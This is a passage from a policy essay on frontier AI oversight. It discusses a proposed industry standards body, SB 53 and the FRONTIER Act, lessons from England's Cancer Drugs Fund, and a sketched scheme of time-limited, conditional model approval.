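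Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The new body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body would also test models itself, and 李 adds that the group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody had said what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

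Without a law that makes membership compulsory, a developer that disliked a verdict could leave and release its model anyway. Bad publicity might deter it, as might large customers that insist on a certificate. But developers would be most tempted to leave when a standard was about to hold back a valuable model, which is when the standard matters. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers can find faults, but somebody also has to make companies fix them.

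The best advice on design comes from Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in July. Nguyen was previously the NSA's chief AI officer. The three worry most about money. Before the 2008 crisis, the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the ratings were far too generous. FINRA tries to avoid this by having more public governors than industry governors, but public governors can acquire conflicts of interest too.

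They would therefore have neutral donors pay for writing the standards, AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public carry out the evaluations. A single agreement would commit companies to several years of funding and give evaluators access to their models, including those in internal use. Without that agreement, a company could withdraw access after a bad result. They also want rules on secrecy in place before the first test, because an organisation that can see every company's unreleased models will attract spies, and officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits.

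Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public won't trust a body that studies only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. An appraisal covering those subjects too would be wider than the one Hassabis has in mind, but it would still mostly assess harms.

### What the law requires

Under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), developers write their own plans for managing severe risks and disclose the evidence behind them. State bodies check the developers' claims but do not approve the models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, describes it as a way of producing evidence for later policy and reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

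In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a broad discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), followed on 23 July. It would put heavier duties on larger developers, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports the bill.

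Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a developer's activities if a catastrophe were imminent (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in the earlier draft, and some events would count even if they had harmed nobody (*Congress moves at tech pace*). Government-licensed private auditors would do much of the checking.

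Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

None of the duties described here concerns benefit. A developer could comply with SB 53, and with everything the FRONTIER Act's sponsors list, by releasing a well-documented model that benefits no one. The closest American rule to a benefit requirement is still the White House memorandum on federal agencies' own AI projects, which binds the agencies that buy AI rather than its developers. Congress could add a requirement for developers at fairly little extra expense. If auditors are already inside the company examining what a model can do, they could also check the developer's evidence on what it adds to the models people have now.

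### Approval that runs out

A model's benefits are hard to prove before anyone has used it, which makes conditional approval attractive. England has tried this with medicines, through managed access. NHS England and the company sign an agreement that sets a price and lists the remaining doubts and the data they will collect to settle them. The Cancer Drugs Fund has worked this way since 2016, and NHS England's *The Innovative Medicines Fund Principles* (2022) extended the arrangement to other diseases.

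At the end NICE appraises the drug again. Three reviews have counted how often the original doubts had gone away by then:

| Review | What it covered | Drugs recommended | Doubts fully settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haycock and colleagues | 20 drugs, up to June 2022 | 19 | For 8 of 20 drugs |
| Afsardeir | 24 drugs, 2022 to 2025 | 23 | For 5 of 24 drugs |
| Okediji and colleagues | 12 random cases since 2016 | Not reported | 11 of 30 doubts |

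*Examining the Effectiveness of the Cancer Drugs Fund* (Haycock, Wright and Woodhouse, 2022) found that six of the 20 companies returned with data that did not match the plan. Of the 14 that kept to the plan, only half fully settled the doubts. The 30 doubts in the last row come from an early analysis, *Does Participation in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund Resolve Uncertainty*, in which NICE staff (Okediji, Austin and colleagues) judged 14 unresolved and five partly resolved.

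The evidence also took a long time. NICE normally expected to review a drug within two years, but *Don't Think Twice, It's All Right* (Kang and Cairns, 2022) found an average of almost three years for the first 24 drugs. *Bridging the Uncertainty* (Afsardeir) found a median of 43.6 months for a later group. The most useful data usually came from following the original trial patients for longer. Officials had expected records of ordinary NHS patients to be valuable, but nine of the 24 reviews that Kang and Cairns examined did not use them in the economic case. For avelumab, the records covered 52 patients with a median follow-up of six months, compared with 116 patients and 16 months in the trial.

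So NICE nearly always said yes in the end, often with its questions unanswered. Its first judgement might have been sound. Companies' estimates of the QALYs gained were much the same at both appraisals, which Afsardeir takes as a sign that the early predictions were fairly accurate, but the companies made both sets of estimates themselves. NICE might also have said yes because it is harder to withdraw a cancer drug once doctors and patients rely on it. Both explanations are probably true of some drugs. The NHS now uses the Cancer Drugs Fund less than it did between 2017 and 2019, partly because it can often negotiate a price low enough to make up for the uncertainty, according to *Trends In Uncertainties And Outcomes Following An Assessment Of Cancer Topic Suitability* (Paul, Wakefield and colleagues, 2025). An AI regulator could not do the same, because a discount for the buyer doesn't compensate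 other people put at risk.

AI developers also use a form of limited access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models, and asked them to use it to secure their software. This was meant to give defenders a head start. About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with added safeguards.

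Two months suits AI much better than 43. But Anthropic chose the participants and decided when to move on, until the White House intervened with export controls. An appraiser would have wanted a comparison too. It could have given the model first to a random half of the willing hospitals and power companies, then counted how many serious flaws each group repaired. But a trial among defenders would reveal little about what attackers would do with the same model. Even the model's abilities were open to dispute. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real improvement in exploiting flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

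### A scheme that might work

Lawmakers could build a workable scheme from these parts, with a statute to give it force:

| Part of the scheme | Rule |
|---|---|
| What triggers it | A model passes set thresholds for dangerous abilities, or a major change takes an approved model past them |
| Who supplies evidence | The developer, with outside evaluators who have full access to check it |
| First decision | Within 30 days: full release, limited release or refusal |
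| Limited release | Three months, renewable once, with a trial against the models already in use |
| Full release | One year, then a short review |

The developer would first state what the model lets people do that they can't do now. Evaluators would spend the 30 days mainly on its dangerous abilities, since a month is too short to learn much about benefit. The regulator would approve a model that added almost no risk and refuse one that exceeded the ceiling on total risk. Only a model in between would go into limited release, where the developer would have to show that it did enough good to justify its added risk.

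The agreement for the limited release would state which result would end the release. This is the main lesson from the Cancer Drugs Fund, where drugs were almost never withdrawn after data collection ended. Refusing approval should also be easier for AI than for cancer drugs, because a hospital that loses a new model can usually go back to the old one, while a cancer patient may have no alternative. Developers would have to wait for full approval before releasing open weights, because nobody can recall them.

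Internal use needs a separate rule. A developer would tell the regulator when an unreleased model passed the thresholds, and evaluators would examine the model before the company used it to help build its successor. Lorica thinks this check is practical in principle but asks who would set the criteria. Other campaigners want companies to deploy a model publicly for three to nine months before using it for their own research. Lorica is less convinced by this proposal, because public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a laboratory's research tools.

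**Release cycles.** If a model lasts 10 to 15 months, as opponents of approval estimate, a month of review and three months of limited release would take up 27% to 40% of its life. Six months of limited release would raise that to between 47% and 70%, so the sketch uses three. Three months is long enough to measure time saved, errors in medical notes or flaws repaired, but too short to measure whether patients live longer. Developers who promised longer survival would have to rely on surrogate outcomes.

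Most updates would have to skip the trial. Suppose five developers each release a model every four months. The regulator would have 15 reviews a year, and at 30 days each they would take 450 days, so it would need at least two teams even if nothing went wrong. If all 15 models also needed trials, most of the trials would finish after the comparator had been replaced by something newer. The scheme is workable if only three or four models a year bring a dangerous new ability. If nearly all of them do, the regulator would have to stop judging individual models and instead approve each company's process for testing and monitoring them, which is roughly what Nguyen and colleagues recommend. That would be faster, but it would give up most of the comparison with existing alternatives.

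An appraiser created by executive order is vulnerable to political pressure because it can be abolished as easily as it was created. Trump called off the first signing of the 2026 order hours before the ceremony and said the next day that it "gets in the way" of staying ahead of China. He signed a lighter version in June (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Oversight by Invitation*). A statute is harder to undo, but it can still leave an agency weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the Act would create the official in charge of its standards and auditors in a single line of its definitions section.

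The regulator would be harder to pressure if its members had fixed terms, it had several years' funding, and it published its reasons. It also matters what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. If the model were then refused, a hostile government could block a company by understaffing the regulator, and if the model were fully released, a developer could secure that release by handing over its data late. A better rule would start the 30 days only when the evidence was complete, and would allow a limited release if the regulator then missed the deadline, unless the evaluators had already found that the model exceeded the ceiling.

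None of this would stop a government from changing the standard, as British ministers can now do with NICE's threshold. The law could at least make ministers do it openly, by requiring the regulator to publish its estimate of a model's benefits and risks before anyone overruled it. Some of the evidence on hacking and weapons would have to stay secret, and a minister could most easily help or punish a company in decisions that relied on that evidence.
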